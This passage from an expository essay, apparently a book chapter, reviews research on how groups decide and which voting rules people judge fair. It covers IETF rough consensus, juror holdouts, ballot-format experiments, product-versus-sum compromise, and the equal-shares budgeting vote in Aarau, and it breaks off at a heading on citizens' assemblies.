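Work teams seldom vote. They usually decide by consensus, talking until nobody objects. Since at least the 1970s, researchers have compared members' support for decisions made in different ways. *The behavioral support of four group decision processes* (Castore and Murnighan, 1976) reports an experiment on the subject.

In a 1986 laboratory study, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three procedures for groups that had to recommend a business strategy. Some groups used ordinary consensus. Others used devil's advocacy, in which part of the group criticises the plan that the rest have drawn up. A third set used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics must also offer a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the two sides then debate.

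Groups that used either kind of structured disagreement made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than consensus groups did. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of the decision.

Unanimous juries argue for longer and often report more satisfaction, but the strategy groups suggest that conflict doesn't always make a decision easier to accept. A juror under unanimity argues for what she believes and can't be outvoted, whereas someone assigned to play devil's advocate has to attack her colleagues' work, and they have to sit through it. Acceptance may be worth some loss of quality when a plan would fail if people carried it out half-heartedly, but it does little for a team that has to decide whether a bridge is safe.

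### Rough consensus in internet engineering

A group of hundreds cannot expect to reach a decision if every member has a veto. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the technical standards that let computers communicate, uses rough consensus to avoid this problem. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014; RFC 7282) explains how rough consensus should work.

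The IETF aims to decide by rough consensus rather than majority rule. To find out what a room thinks, a chair may ask people to hum for one option and then for another. According to *How the IETF works*, humming shows the direction and strength of opinion without producing a count. Whether anybody disagrees, and why, matters more than the result of the hum. Resnick says a group has rough consensus when it has addressed every issue, but not necessarily accommodated each one.

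Suppose a working group wants to adopt a compact message format, and one engineer objects that older devices will misread it. The group could accommodate her objection by changing the format. It could also address the objection without accommodating it, either by testing the devices and finding that they ignore such messages, or by agreeing that a few will fail and deciding that the gain in speed is worth it. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if she maintains her objection, because the group has understood her point and has a reason for going ahead.

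If nobody can answer an objection, the chair should not go ahead, even if only one person raised it. Resnick accepts that a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, and that five in favour and a hundred against might be, if the five have answered every objection from the hundred.

Rough consensus is therefore weaker than consensus in the ordinary sense, because a member can maintain an objection and still lose. The group can override her only by answering her objection, not by outvoting her as under majority rule. The Finnish euthanasia experiment did not test replies to the losers' own objections. Resnick sets out the procedure but does not test how objectors feel about it, including whether such replies console them.

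The chair also gains a good deal of power, because the chair has to decide whether a reply to an objection is adequate, and the objector will often think it isn't. This is easier for engineers, who can test many claims and roughly agree about what counts as a fault. A town arguing over a mosque or a housing estate may have no shared standard for when an objection has been answered, so a chair who declared the matter settled would seem to be taking sides.

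### Persuaded or worn down

Critics of consensus suspect that it hides pressure to conform. Diamond and colleagues cite a classic finding that jurors in the minority on the first vote reverse the majority in only about one case in ten. In most other cases the minority joins the majority. That could happen because the majority had better arguments or because it was more patient, so the outcome alone can't show whether the critics are right.

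There are signs that holdouts are sometimes persuaded and sometimes agree reluctantly. In *War and Peace in the Jury Room*, Sundby used jurors' accounts to study how majorities win over holdouts on juries that must agree on whether to sentence a convicted defendant to death. These accounts cover both the arguments and the psychological process, but jurors who gave in have a motive to remember being convinced. The lower confidence on the unanimous juries in *Inside the Jury* could mean that some members agreed reluctantly. It could also mean that longer exposure to the other side left them less sure, which would count in favour of unanimity.

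This charge is less damaging because minorities also put pressure on majorities. In those same juries, the final verdict often differed from the one that eight members had backed, and three juries refused to agree.

Majority rule does not remove the pressure on dissenters either. On one Arizona jury, seven members had agreed on an award and did not need the vote of the eighth, who wanted a larger one. They kept trying to convince her, and applauded when she gave in. She changed her mind because insurance had already covered the medical bills, which the law did not allow the jury to consider. On another jury, the foreperson disagreed with the verdict but signed for the whole group, explaining that her vote made no difference. Both verdicts are unanimous in the official record.

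Majority rule at least allows a record of disagreement. Consensus leaves no count of reluctant members, so when everyone endorses a statement, including one that an AI system drafted for the group, we can't tell how many were content with it. Each member could answer a private questionnaire on whether she thinks the decision is right and whether she is willing to go along with it. A member who thinks the decision is wrong but is willing to go along with it is not evidence against consensus, which requires only that she no longer maintains an objection. The critics' case depends on members who would answer no to both questions.

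## Which ways of counting votes people judge fair: laboratory comparisons

A group with many options must decide how much to ask each voter and how to combine the answers. Few experiments have tested which methods people think are fair. In one, participants gave much higher ratings to a ballot that let them score every option than to one that let them name only a favourite. In others, people choosing for groups they did not belong to tended to prefer a compromise to the majority's favourite or the option with the largest total benefit.

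### Four ballots for the same question

Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues (2024), in *How voting rules impact legitimacy*, compared four ballot formats in an online experiment run from Zurich in July 2021. The 120 participants came from 22 countries and were 25 years old on average, and 36% were women. Using a phone app, they voted first on their favourite colour and then on four questions about COVID-19, each with five possible answers. They answered every question once with each ballot format.

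Kunz, Banaie and colleagues (2023), in *VoteLab*, describe the app and give the wording of the questions. One question was which criterion should give COVID-19 patients access to intensive care. The options were being the youngest, being the oldest, not having refused vaccination, not having broken lockdown rules, and not having damaged one's own health, for example by smoking. A voter answered in four ways:

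- Single choice: she picked one criterion. The researchers call this majority voting, but with five options the winner may have far less than half the votes, so it is really plurality voting.
- Combined approval voting: she marked each criterion "approve", "neutral" or "disapprove", worth 1, 0 and −1 points.
- Range voting: she gave each criterion from 0 to 4 points, and could give several criteria the same number.
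- Modified Borda count: she ranked as many criteria as she liked. The lowest one she ranked got one point, the next got two, and so on, while unranked criteria got nothing. Ranking only her favourite gave it one point, but ranking three others below it gave it four.

Participants knew that the option with the highest total would win whichever ballot format was used. The experiment therefore varied the ballot format but not the aggregation rule.

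The winner depended on the type of ballot on three of the four COVID-19 questions, and the intensive-care question had three different winners. Some contests were very close. In the single-choice vote on intensive care, the two leading criteria got 26.5% and 26.4%. On the fourth question, every type of ballot produced the same winner, which got 63% of the single-choice votes. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that the ballot matters most when opinions are polarised, but four questions are too few to tell whether polarisation or the closeness of the contests explains the different winners.

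### How participants rated the ballots

Participants rated each ballot from 0 to 4 after the colour vote and again after the COVID-19 votes. The legitimacy scale was a single statement, that they "would comply with the result and accept it as fair", and that it reflected their own and other people's opinions. The tables in an earlier version of the study, *Preferential voting prevails as most legitimate in polarized decision-making contexts* (2023), give these ratings:

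| Ballot | Colours: mean | Colours: median | COVID-19: mean | COVID-19: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 2.26 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Combined approval | 2.59 | 3 | 2.60 | 3 |
| Range voting | 2.96 | 3 | 3.21 | 4 |
| Modified Borda count | 2.84 | 3 | 2.74 | 3 |

On the COVID-19 questions, participants rated range voting significantly higher than every other ballot and single choice significantly lower. On the colour questions, they still preferred range voting and the modified Borda count to single choice, but their ratings did not differ significantly between range voting and the modified Borda count, or between combined approval and single choice.

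The text of the 2024 article appears to swap the two settings. It reports no significant difference between single choice and combined approval on the COVID-19 questions, although the means there differ by almost a full point. It also offers an explanation for a tie between range voting and the modified Borda count on COVID-19, but the tables show that they tied on colours.

The statement combines compliance, fairness and representation. Hausladen and colleagues justify this with earlier work in which people's answers on acceptance, fairness, trust and representation were correlated for ordinary political decisions. However, fairness and acceptance diverged in the Swedish classes, and Swiss citizens judged the parts of an unfamiliar procedure separately. Few participants had probably used a modified Borda count before, so a single rating may hide similar differences.

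Most of the COVID-19 questions were also an odd test of compliance, because only the intensive-care question called for a policy. The others were about people's biggest worry about vaccines, the most effective protection against infection and the worst problem caused by lockdown. It is hard to see how someone would comply with the result of a vote on the biggest worry.

### What the two settings can show

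Range voting's lead over single choice doubled, from 0.70 points on colours to 1.48 on COVID-19, mainly because single choice's mean rating fell by 0.53. Range voting's mean rating rose by 0.25, which was barely significant (p = 0.043).

This is decent evidence that people's opinion of a ballot can change, but it doesn't show that polarisation changed it. The vote on colours always came first, and participants always used the ballots in the same order, from single choice to the modified Borda count. By the second rating, they had practised with the detailed ballots and had repeatedly seen what they could not express with a single choice. They also gave each ballot only one rating for all four COVID-19 questions, so the researchers could not check whether the more divisive questions lowered a ballot's rating.

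Because each participant used all four ballots, the differences in ratings between ballots can't be due to some participants rating more harshly than others. But direct comparison may exaggerate those differences. Someone who has just scored five criteria may find it crude to pick one, which may not bother a voter who has never done anything else. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people judge ballots when comparing them, as citizens considering a reform do, than of how content voters are with the only ballot they know.

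A sample of 120 mostly young adults is also a weak basis for generalising to an electorate, especially since they had no stake in the outcome. The researchers did not measure how ratings depended on whether a participant's preferred option won, although the Swedish experiments suggest that this matters a great deal.

Real stakes could also make range voting in particular seem less fair. A voter can help her favourite by giving it four points and everything else zero, even if she likes several options. Of the 62 participants who answered a question about strategic voting, only one reported doing it, but without real stakes they had no reason to vote strategically. People who score options honestly might judge range voting less fair if they suspected that others were exaggerating.

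About a third of voters did not put the same option at the top of all four ballots. These inconsistent voters still rated range voting above single choice, with averages of 2.93 and 2.00, though the gap was smaller than among consistent voters, whose averages were 3.36 and 1.57. They did not rate the modified Borda count significantly above single choice. Hausladen and colleagues' claim that detailed ballots seem more legitimate than single choice only to people with well-defined preferences is therefore too broad, and fits the modified Borda count better than range voting.

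### Adding benefits or multiplying them

All four ballots were counted by adding, which lets a large gain for one person outweigh losses for others. Suppose one option gives two parties utilities of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each, where utility measures how good an option is for a party. Adding the utilities favours the unequal option, by 11 to 10, while multiplying them favours the equal one, by 25 to 10.

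Multiplying utilities helps whoever has least because the product responds to proportional changes. Raising one party's utility from 1 to 2 doubles the product, but raising it from 10 to 11 increases the product by only a tenth. The product comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, and philosophers connect it with contractualism, which looks for terms everyone could agree to. Adding utilities is the utilitarian method.

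Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested which method better matches people's judgements. American adults imagined that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. In the main set of scenarios, each group gained 1, 51 or 101 units. For example, participants saw these reductions in the cost of a medical visit, in dollars:

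| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The question was which proposal was "the best compromise". Some participants saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts. In one chart the largest area marked the proposal with the highest sum, and in another the largest volume marked the one with the highest product. When the two formulas disagreed, participants chose as follows, with 216 responses in each row:

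| Charts | Highest product | Highest sum | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% |

Across all four conditions, 68% of responses matched the product and 14% matched the sum. The product did best with the chart designed to represent sums, so the charts did not simply steer people towards the formula they illustrated. But many participants seem to have struggled without a chart. When both formulas favoured the same proposal, only 42% of those without a chart chose it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

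These results don't show that people multiply the benefits, and Moore and colleagues don't claim this. Someone would also choose 51 dollars for everyone if they disliked leaving a group with almost nothing, or if they added up the benefits and subtracted a penalty for inequality. The researchers tested penalties of different sizes and found that participants preferred the option with the highest product whenever the two methods gave different results. At two penalty sizes, the methods always gave the same result, so the experiment could not distinguish them. The word "compromise" in the question may also have suggested splitting the benefits, and asking about the best proposal might have produced different answers.

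### The problem of where zero is

Another weakness of the product is that its recommendation can depend on where zero is set. Adding 20 to every number in the two-party example changes the options to (30, 21) and (25, 25). Their products are 630 and 625, so multiplying now favours the unequal option, even though nobody's gain from choosing one option over the other has changed. The sum still favours the unequal option by one point.

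Moore and colleagues avoided this difficulty by describing every benefit as a gain over the present situation. But if the gains in the table were extra years of life, and everyone would otherwise live another 30 years, multiplying the gains would favour proposal three, while multiplying the total years left would favour proposal two, since 31 × 131 × 131 is slightly more than 81 × 81 × 81. The experiment did not vary the starting point, so it can't show which calculation people would find fairer. In bargaining theory, zero is what each party would get without an agreement, but that rewards parties who would do well without one.

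The sum has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the size of each party's units. Doubling the second party's utilities in the original example changes the options to (10, 2) and (5, 10), and the sum now favours the equal option, by 15 to 12. The product favours that option before and after the change, because doubling one party's scale doubles both products. Multiplying therefore avoids part of the problem that made Arrow reject adding up the strength of people's preferences, but it requires agreement on what counts as getting nothing.

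In practice the two formulas may seldom disagree. When Moore and colleagues applied them to data from Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists and weighs the values for and against an action, the formulas gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 cases. The researchers also gave their scenarios to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, whose answers favoured the product even more than people's did. But when both formulas selected the same proposal in the main set of scenarios, GPT-4 mostly did no better than chance at choosing it, so it was a poor model of human judgements of compromise.

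### Choosing for others when only rankings are known

Groups rarely know how much each member would benefit from each option. In Ambuehl and Bernheim's *Interpreting the Will of the People* (2021), students acted as planners who assigned work to groups of five online workers, knowing only how each worker ranked three options. The planners gained nothing from any particular assignment, but the researchers carried out some of their decisions with real workers.

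Suppose two of five workers rank the options A, B, C and the other three rank them C, B, A. C wins under both majority rule and the Borda count, but nobody ranks B last. If a first place is worth 1 point, a second place s points (between 0 and 1) and a last place 0, C gets 3 points and B gets 5s, so B wins if s is above 0.6. If four of the five workers put C first, B wins only if s is above 0.8.

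The researchers estimated from 17 such choices how much each planner valued a second place. More than 60% of the planners acted as if they valued it above 0.5, the value of s in the Borda count. The two most common patterns were the Borda count itself and coming close to minimising last places. Few planners consistently followed the majority. Experiments in which members of the public in the United States and Sweden divided donations among charities gave similar results.

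On the nine-member committee, most of these planners would probably have chosen B, which nobody ranks last. Their choices fit the German survey, in which the success of people's least-liked party mattered more than that of their favourite. But Ambuehl and Bernheim studied the planners' judgements, not the workers' reactions. A worker who narrowly missed her first choice might view the compromise less favourably than the planners did.

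### When a group should declare itself undecided

A group can also refuse to choose, and in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) tested when outsiders think it should. In 2015 they recruited 400 Americans online and had each read descriptions of six ten-member committees that disagreed over the evidence for a conclusion. For example, one committee had to decide whether a government should stock up on flu medicine, and its members disagreed about whether the expert recommending it had a financial interest.

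Participants judged whether the committee should adopt the conclusion that the majority's views supported or declare itself undecided and leave the matter for further investigation. The votes were nine to one or six to four, and half of the conclusions would harm somebody, for example by banning a football player for three games.

In 64% of responses, participants thought the committee should follow the majority. The share was 59% when the decision would harm someone and 68% when it would not. It was 58% when the vote was six to four. The article gives 64% for votes of nine to one, but this doesn't fit the overall figure, and its statistical analysis implies about 70%. Even when a narrow majority wanted to harm someone, participants were roughly evenly split, and they did not significantly prefer that the group remain undecided in any condition.

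Some participants read that every member would have to defend the decision or share the blame if it proved wrong. This made no significant difference to how protective they were of the minority, although Awad and colleagues had expected it to make them more protective. One explanation they offer is that members would also have to defend declaring the group undecided, possibly when all ten of them had made up their minds.

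The participants' judgements resemble Buchanan and Tullock's advice to require more agreement for graver decisions, though the effects were modest. Indecision also did fairly little harm in the vignettes, since somebody could still settle the matter later. People might have supported the majority more strongly if waiting could have left patients without medicine.

### Is it fair, or does it help my side?

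Unlike outsiders, members often can't judge a rule without asking what they would gain from it. On the nine-member committee, plurality elects A, the runoff elects C and the Borda count elects B. If members know this and care only about the result, they will rank the three rules as they rank the three options. Voting on the rules would then only repeat the original disagreement, because whichever rule is used to count the votes would win.

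Some evidence suggests that people do not judge ballots purely by which side they are on. For each of four COVID-19 questions, Hausladen and colleagues sorted participants into three camps by their views and tested whether the camps rated the four ballots differently. None of the 16 tests found a significant difference. But the camps were small, the votes had no consequences, and participants gave each ballot a single rating for all four questions together. People might be less impartial if their side had just lost an important vote.

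Other economists, including Engelmann and Grüner, have had participants choose between voting procedures directly. Ambuehl and Bernheim point out that such choices are hard to interpret. Participants have to work out what each rule would do, and might reject an appealing rule once they saw its results. They may also choose strategically. If a committee member who supports option A votes for plurality, we can't tell from her choice alone whether she thinks plurality is fair or wants A to win.

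An experimenter could better separate fairness from self-interest by having people choose a rule before they learn which option benefits them, and again afterwards. If A's supporters switched from the Borda count to plurality once they learned their interests, that would suggest self-interest. Even the first choice would not be purely about fairness, since Rae's argument for majority rule is based on a member's own chance of getting her way.

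Outsiders' choices are therefore better evidence of what people think is fair, while members' choices are better evidence of which rules a group would adopt. A committee can bring its members' choices closer to those of outsiders by choosing its voting rule before anyone proposes an option. This works less well when there are permanent factions, because their members can predict which rules will favour them whatever the options are.

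## Proportional voting on a city budget in Aarau

When a group can choose only one option, compromise usually means settling for second choices. A city with money for several projects can fund different projects for different groups, but the usual way of counting votes often doesn't achieve this. In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau let people vote on how to spend 50,000 francs and counted the votes by the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the money to spend on projects they support. The city funded 17 projects this way, whereas the usual rule would have funded seven. Most of the voters surveyed afterwards thought equal shares was the fairer rule, but there is much less evidence from the surveys about why they thought so.

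### The greedy rule and the method of equal shares

Most cities that run participatory budgeting use the greedy rule. It ranks the projects by votes and funds them from the top down, skipping any project that costs more than the money left.

Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100. Six of them support projects A and B, which cost 50 each, and the other four support project C, which costs 40. The greedy rule funds A and B because they have the most votes, and this spends the whole budget. The other four voters get nothing, although their 40% share of the budget would have paid for C.

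The method of equal shares works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters, on paper only. Each voter gets 10.
2. Find the projects whose supporters have enough money between them to pay the full cost. The six voters have 60, which is enough for A or B, and the four have 40, which is exactly enough for C.
3. Fund the project whose cost can be spread most evenly over its supporters, and charge them for it. A and B tie, so suppose a tie-break selects A. Its six supporters pay 8.33 each and have 1.67 left.
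4. Repeat until no supporters can afford another project. The six voters now have only 10 between them, so they can't pay for B. The four pay 10 each for C.

Equal shares therefore funds A and C and leaves 10 unspent. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) describes the process as voters forming coalitions to "buy" projects.

Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, give the exact rule for the third step. For each project, they find the number q that solves this equation:

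cost = sum over all supporters of the smaller of (q × u) and b

Here b is the money a supporter has left, u is the benefit she is assumed to get from the project, and q is the price she pays per unit of benefit. The method funds the project with the lowest q. Cities usually assume that a project's benefit to each supporter equals its cost. For A, 50 = 6 × q × 50, so q is 1/6. For C, q is 1/4, so the method funds A first. A supporter who can't afford her full payment pays what she has left, and the others cover the difference. If voters distribute points, those who gave a project more points pay more of its cost.

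Which result is better depends on the standard used. If a voter's benefit is the money spent on projects she supports, the greedy rule gives six voters 100 each and four voters nothing, a total of 600. Equal shares gives six voters 50 each and four voters 40 each, a total of 460. The greedy rule therefore has the higher sum, but equal shares has the higher product, because a single voter with nothing makes the product zero.

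Cities have several ways to spend the remainder. One, called Add1, raises every voter's share by one unit at a time and reruns the method, stopping before the chosen projects exceed the real budget. This doesn't help in the example, because nothing changes until each share reaches 17, when the six voters can also afford B and the three projects would cost 140. But suppose two of the six also supported a project D that cost 10. With shares of 14, those two could pay for D after paying for A, and the city would spend exactly 100. A city can also give the remainder to the most popular project that still fits. Aarau combined the two approaches.

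### Seventeen projects instead of seven

In *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) evaluated the Aarau vote, which they had helped the city design. Citizens proposed 161 ideas, and 33 projects reached the ballot. In June 2023, 1,703 people voted online, and about a fifth of them were not official residents of the city. Each voter distributed 10 points among at least three projects.

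Fricker and colleagues compared the result with what the greedy rule would have produced from the same ballots:

| | Greedy rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 7 | 17 |
| Average cost in francs | 7,086 | 2,906 |
| Budget spent | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Representation of voters | 41% | 58% |

Representation here seems to mean the share of a voter's points that went to winning projects, as Pournaras and colleagues define it. If so, the average voter gave almost six of her ten points to winning projects, compared with about four under the greedy rule.

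The best-known losing project was "Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular. It had the support of 34% of voters but would have cost 40% of the budget. The greedy rule would have funded it. Under equal shares, its supporters started with only 34% of the money, so their combined initial shares could not have covered it.

Two Polish cities that used equal shares in 2023 had similar results. Świecie funded 17 projects instead of nine, and Wieliczka funded 30 instead of 23. In each city the second most popular project lost. Świecie's had 24.4% support but would have cost 36.6% of the budget, and Wieliczka's had 8.9% support but would have cost 10%.

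In Aarau, five of the 18 districts got more projects than they would have under the greedy rule, and none got fewer. Most of the gains went to the edges of the city. Pournaras and colleagues also found that equal shares reduced the variation in success rates between districts by 44%. However, these figures are based on the number of projects, not their cost, so a district that gets two benches scores higher than one that gets a playground.

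The comparison also assumes that people would have proposed the same projects and voted the same way under either rule. They might not have, because the organisers had told residents about equal shares and warned that it would be hard to get expensive projects funded. Proposals in Aarau averaged about 14% of the budget, roughly half the average in 345 earlier votes elsewhere that used the greedy rule. The greedy rule would have selected the seven projects from these ballots, but a vote held under that rule in Aarau might have funded different ones.

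Pournaras and colleagues also compare Aarau with Zurich, which used the greedy rule in 2021 and attracted only 1,804 voters from a population about 19 times as large. They count Aarau's higher turnout in favour of their approach. But the difference can't be attributed to the counting rule, because the cities differ in too many other ways, including their size and Aarau's use of posted invitations to its citizens.

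### The surveys before and after the vote

The researchers surveyed residents in early 2023 and again after the result. They measured changes of opinion among the 252 people who took both surveys and voted. Before the vote, 54% preferred equal shares to the greedy rule, and 80% did afterwards. The proportion who thought equal shares was fairer rose from 45% to 89%.

Both changes were statistically significant, but people compared the results of a simple invented vote in the first survey and the projects that each rule would have funded in Aarau in the second. Some might have favoured equal shares from the start if they had seen a list of 17 local projects next to a list of seven. The increase therefore combines the effects of taking part, seeing a more vivid example, and months of publicity for a method that the city had already adopted.

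The 252 respondents were also only 15% of voters. They had answered a first survey, left an email address and then answered a second survey, so they were probably keener on the project than the average voter.

Only 41% thought it fair that popular projects are hard to fund under equal shares. Many people evidently considered it the fairer rule overall but did not approve of this part of it.

According to Fricker and colleagues, 343 people surveyed in Aarau rated their acceptance of the outcome at 8.4 out of 10 on average and their satisfaction with it at 6.4. But high acceptance may be normal in Swiss local politics. In the municipality of Ehrendingen, where residents approve the annual budget by ordinary majority vote, average acceptance was 9.2 in one year and 8.5 in the next. The two places voted on different things, so this doesn't show that equal shares reduces acceptance, but there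 is also no sign that it increases acceptance.

### The claim of causal evidence

Pournaras and colleagues say they provide "causal evidence showing that citizens prefer proportional voting methods". Their surveys support the claim that most respondents preferred equal shares after the vote. The causal claim rests on a separate analysis that tried to explain why some people changed their minds.

The researchers sorted voters into four groups by which rule they preferred before and after the vote. They then trained machine-learning models to predict each voter's group from survey answers on topics such as altruism, trust, political interest and favoured projects. The best model they describe was right about 86% of the time. To find out which answers mattered, they removed answers one by one and used SHAP, a technique that divides a model's prediction among its inputs. People who switched to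 equal shares tended to be more altruistic and readier to compromise, while those who switched to the greedy rule tended to be mistrustful, dissatisfied and self-interested.

SHAP shows which factors a model uses to make its predictions, but those factors may not cause people's opinions. Dissatisfaction could help predict a switch to the greedy rule because dissatisfied people reject the method, because people who reject the method become dissatisfied, or because losing a favourite project causes both. The model could be equally accurate in all three cases.

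The results also have a simpler explanation than democratic values, which is that people may prefer the rule that helps their own side. People who switched to the greedy rule were more likely to have supported the expensive popular project that lost, and the outcome represented them poorly. People who switched to equal shares were more likely to have opposed that project, and the outcome represented them well. This explanation also matches the large effect of outcome favourability in the Swedish experiments. Pournaras and colleagues associate those who switched to the greedy rule with "democratic backsliding", which seems unfair to people who may just have wanted that project.

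The better evidence concerns the losers as a whole. Supporters of "Wild bees' paradise" still preferred equal shares on balance and considered it fairer, even though their project lost under that method. Pournaras (2026) makes this a central argument for such methods in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst of Upgrading Democracy*. But every voter had to support at least three projects, so someone whose bee project lost could easily have had two others funded, unlike the losing side in a referendum. Leaving fewer people with nothing is an advantage of the method, but it also means that the survey did not really test whether people accept equal shares when they lose everything.

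A proper causal test would resemble the village experiments in Indonesia and Afghanistan. Researchers would randomly assign a rule to each city, announce it before anyone proposed a project, and ask the same questions in every city afterwards.

### Students judge two unnamed methods

The experiment by Yang and colleagues avoids some of these problems because participants judged two outcomes without knowing which rule had produced each. In March 2023, 180 students in Zurich voted on 24 invented or adapted city projects with a budget of 60,000 francs. They then saw two sets of winners, labelled A and B. The greedy rule had selected one set and equal shares the other, both from the votes of 200 simulated people.

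On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the equal shares outcome higher than the greedy outcome for both fairness (an average of 3.61 versus 2.99) and satisfaction (3.44 versus 2.83). For about half of the participants, the simulated voters strongly favoured projects from one district and category, which is the kind of division equal shares is meant to handle.

Yang and colleagues also counted how many of each participant's five chosen projects won. Under the greedy rule, participants with more winning projects tended to rate the outcome as fairer, with a correlation of 0.21. Under equal shares, the correlation was only 0.02. Participants with more winning projects tended to be more satisfied under both rules.

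This is encouraging for equal shares, since losers have little reason to accept a rule that seems fair only to winners. But the difference between the correlations is modest, and with 180 people it could be partly due to chance. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in fairness ratings. Participants also knew that the winners came from a simulation, not their own votes, so nobody had really lost anything.

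Personal benefit mattered more when participants chose between the methods for a vote that affected their pay. Fricker and colleagues analysed the same experiment and found that the difference in satisfaction (coefficient 0.93) predicted this choice better than the difference in fairness (0.55). Participants could recognise equal shares as fairer and still choose mainly by which outcome they preferred.

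The researchers then gave each participant one of three explanations and asked about fairness again. On a scale from −2 to 2, the averages changed as follows:

| Explanation | Greedy rule | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| How each rule works | 0.11 to 0.16 | 0.54 to 1.03 |
| How much individual voters gained | slightly negative to slightly positive | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| How the money was divided among districts and categories | near zero to −0.31 | 0.64 to 0.97 |

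Every explanation increased support for the equal shares rule, and the one describing how it works increased it most. The greedy rule lost support only when people saw charts of how it divided the money. All three explanations were accurate, so a city can noticeably change how fair a rule looks by choosing which facts to publish.

### Ballots that people like and ballots that are easy

Early results from this experiment helped persuade Aarau to use a 10-point ballot. Each student had voted on the same projects with six ballot formats and then ranked the formats for use by a city:

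| Ballot format | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Choose five projects and rank them | 2.31 |
| Choose five projects and divide 10 points among them | 2.36 |
| Divide 10 points among any projects | 3.11 |
| Choose five projects | 3.93 |
| Divide five points among any projects | 4.38 |
| Choose any number of projects | 4.93 |

Participants found choosing any number of projects the easiest voting format, but they recommended it least. Many complained that it didn't let them show which projects mattered most to them. How well a format captured their preferences strongly predicted whether they recommended it, while ease of use made almost no difference.

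Two larger studies favour a simpler ballot called k-approval, in which a voter ticks up to a fixed number of favourites. In *Participatory Budgeting Designs for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal had just over 1,800 online participants vote in invented city elections, each using one of six formats. Participants completed the k-approval ballot fastest and gave it the highest ratings for ease, although its lead in ease over dividing 100 points among the projects was not significant. They also rated it higher than the points ballot for capturing their preferences, even though a points ballot records more information.

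In an earlier study, *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*, Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues asked more than 1,200 people which items they would take to a desert island. Voting by k-approval took 45 seconds on average, dividing 100 points took 96 seconds, and ranking the items by value for money took almost three minutes. The k-approval votes also best matched the values people gave the items when asked directly. However, participants did not rate it significantly easier than most other formats, and they rated it among the least expressive.

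The three studies mostly agree that simple ballots demand less of voters, but they disagree about whether voters find them adequate, perhaps because their designs differed. Fairstein and colleagues' participants used only one format, so they had nothing to compare it with. Yang's participants used all six, and the desert island participants who rated the formats also divided 100 points among the items. As in the experiment with COVID-19 questions, people may be content with a simple ballot until they have tried a more detailed one. The points ballots also differed in difficulty, since dividing 10 points is less work than dividing 100 among as many as 20 projects.

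A ballot can also feel expressive without leading to a better decision. In the desert island study, k-approval votes led to choices within 0.5% of the highest possible total benefit. Choices based on full rankings, which participants considered the most expressive format, fell about 8% short of it.

The choice of ballot matters less if the city counts votes by equal shares. Fairstein and colleagues found that equal shares funded almost the same projects whichever ballot format people used, while the greedy rule often funded different ones. The equal shares results also rarely changed when the researchers counted only a random quarter to half of the votes. A city using equal shares could choose whichever ballot its residents prefer. It would have less reason to be confident that low turnout leaves the results unchanged, because people who don't vote are not a random sample.

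### What a city gives up

The main drawback of equal shares is that it funds fewer large projects. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) finds that it often drops one of the four most popular projects that the greedy rule would have funded, and warns that the city may lose some of the benefit. Seventeen small projects are not necessarily worth more to a city than seven larger ones, and someone has to carry out all 17. By the end of 2024, Aarau had completed nine of them, given more time to five and found that three could not go ahead.

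The severity of this drawback depends on how the method measures a project's benefit to a voter. Fairstein and colleagues found that equal shares rarely funded expensive projects, but they assumed that every project a voter ticks is worth the same to her, whatever it costs. Under that assumption, project D in the ten-voter example would have a q of 5, compared with 8.33 for A, and the method would fund D first although it has only two supporters. If the benefit is instead assumed to equal the cost, A comes first. Yang and colleagues found that this second version funded a more even mixture of cheap and expensive projects.

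The greedy rule ranks projects by votes alone, so the sponsors of a popular project can add extras without lowering its rank. Equal shares has an advantage here because a higher price uses up more of the supporters' money. If A cost 61 instead of 50, its six supporters could not afford it with their original shares.

Equal shares also works only when there is something to divide. A city can't use it to choose one site for a new school, and the same problem may arise when people with different values have to share one AI model.

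Equal shares is also harder to explain than the greedy rule. Among the students who read how the two rules work, 87% said they understood the greedy rule well and 49% said the same of equal shares. In Aarau, after months of leaflets and press coverage, 53% of the surveyed voters said they understood how equal shares calculates the winners. Explaining the calculation to voters in Aarau added only about five percentage points to the shift towards equal shares, beyond the effect of seeing the results. People can apparently support the method without understanding the calculation, at least while they like what it funds. Someone whose project narrowly loses under the greedy rule can check the result by comparing vote totals and prices, but under equal shares she would probably have to trust the city's software.

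## Citizens' assemblies and the people who were not in the room

Aarau could put its project budget to a public vote because most people can judge a playground without much study. An abortion law takes more thought, and some governments ask a mini-public, a body of citizens chosen by lot, to study the question and make recommendations. The best-known Irish assembly had 99 members in a country of several million, so the decision also has to be acceptable to people who took no part. Discussion seems to help members see a question in similar terms without making them agree. People outside the assembly accept an unwelcome decision slightly more readily if the assembly recommended it, but a referendum increases acceptance about twice as much.

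### Five weekends on abortion

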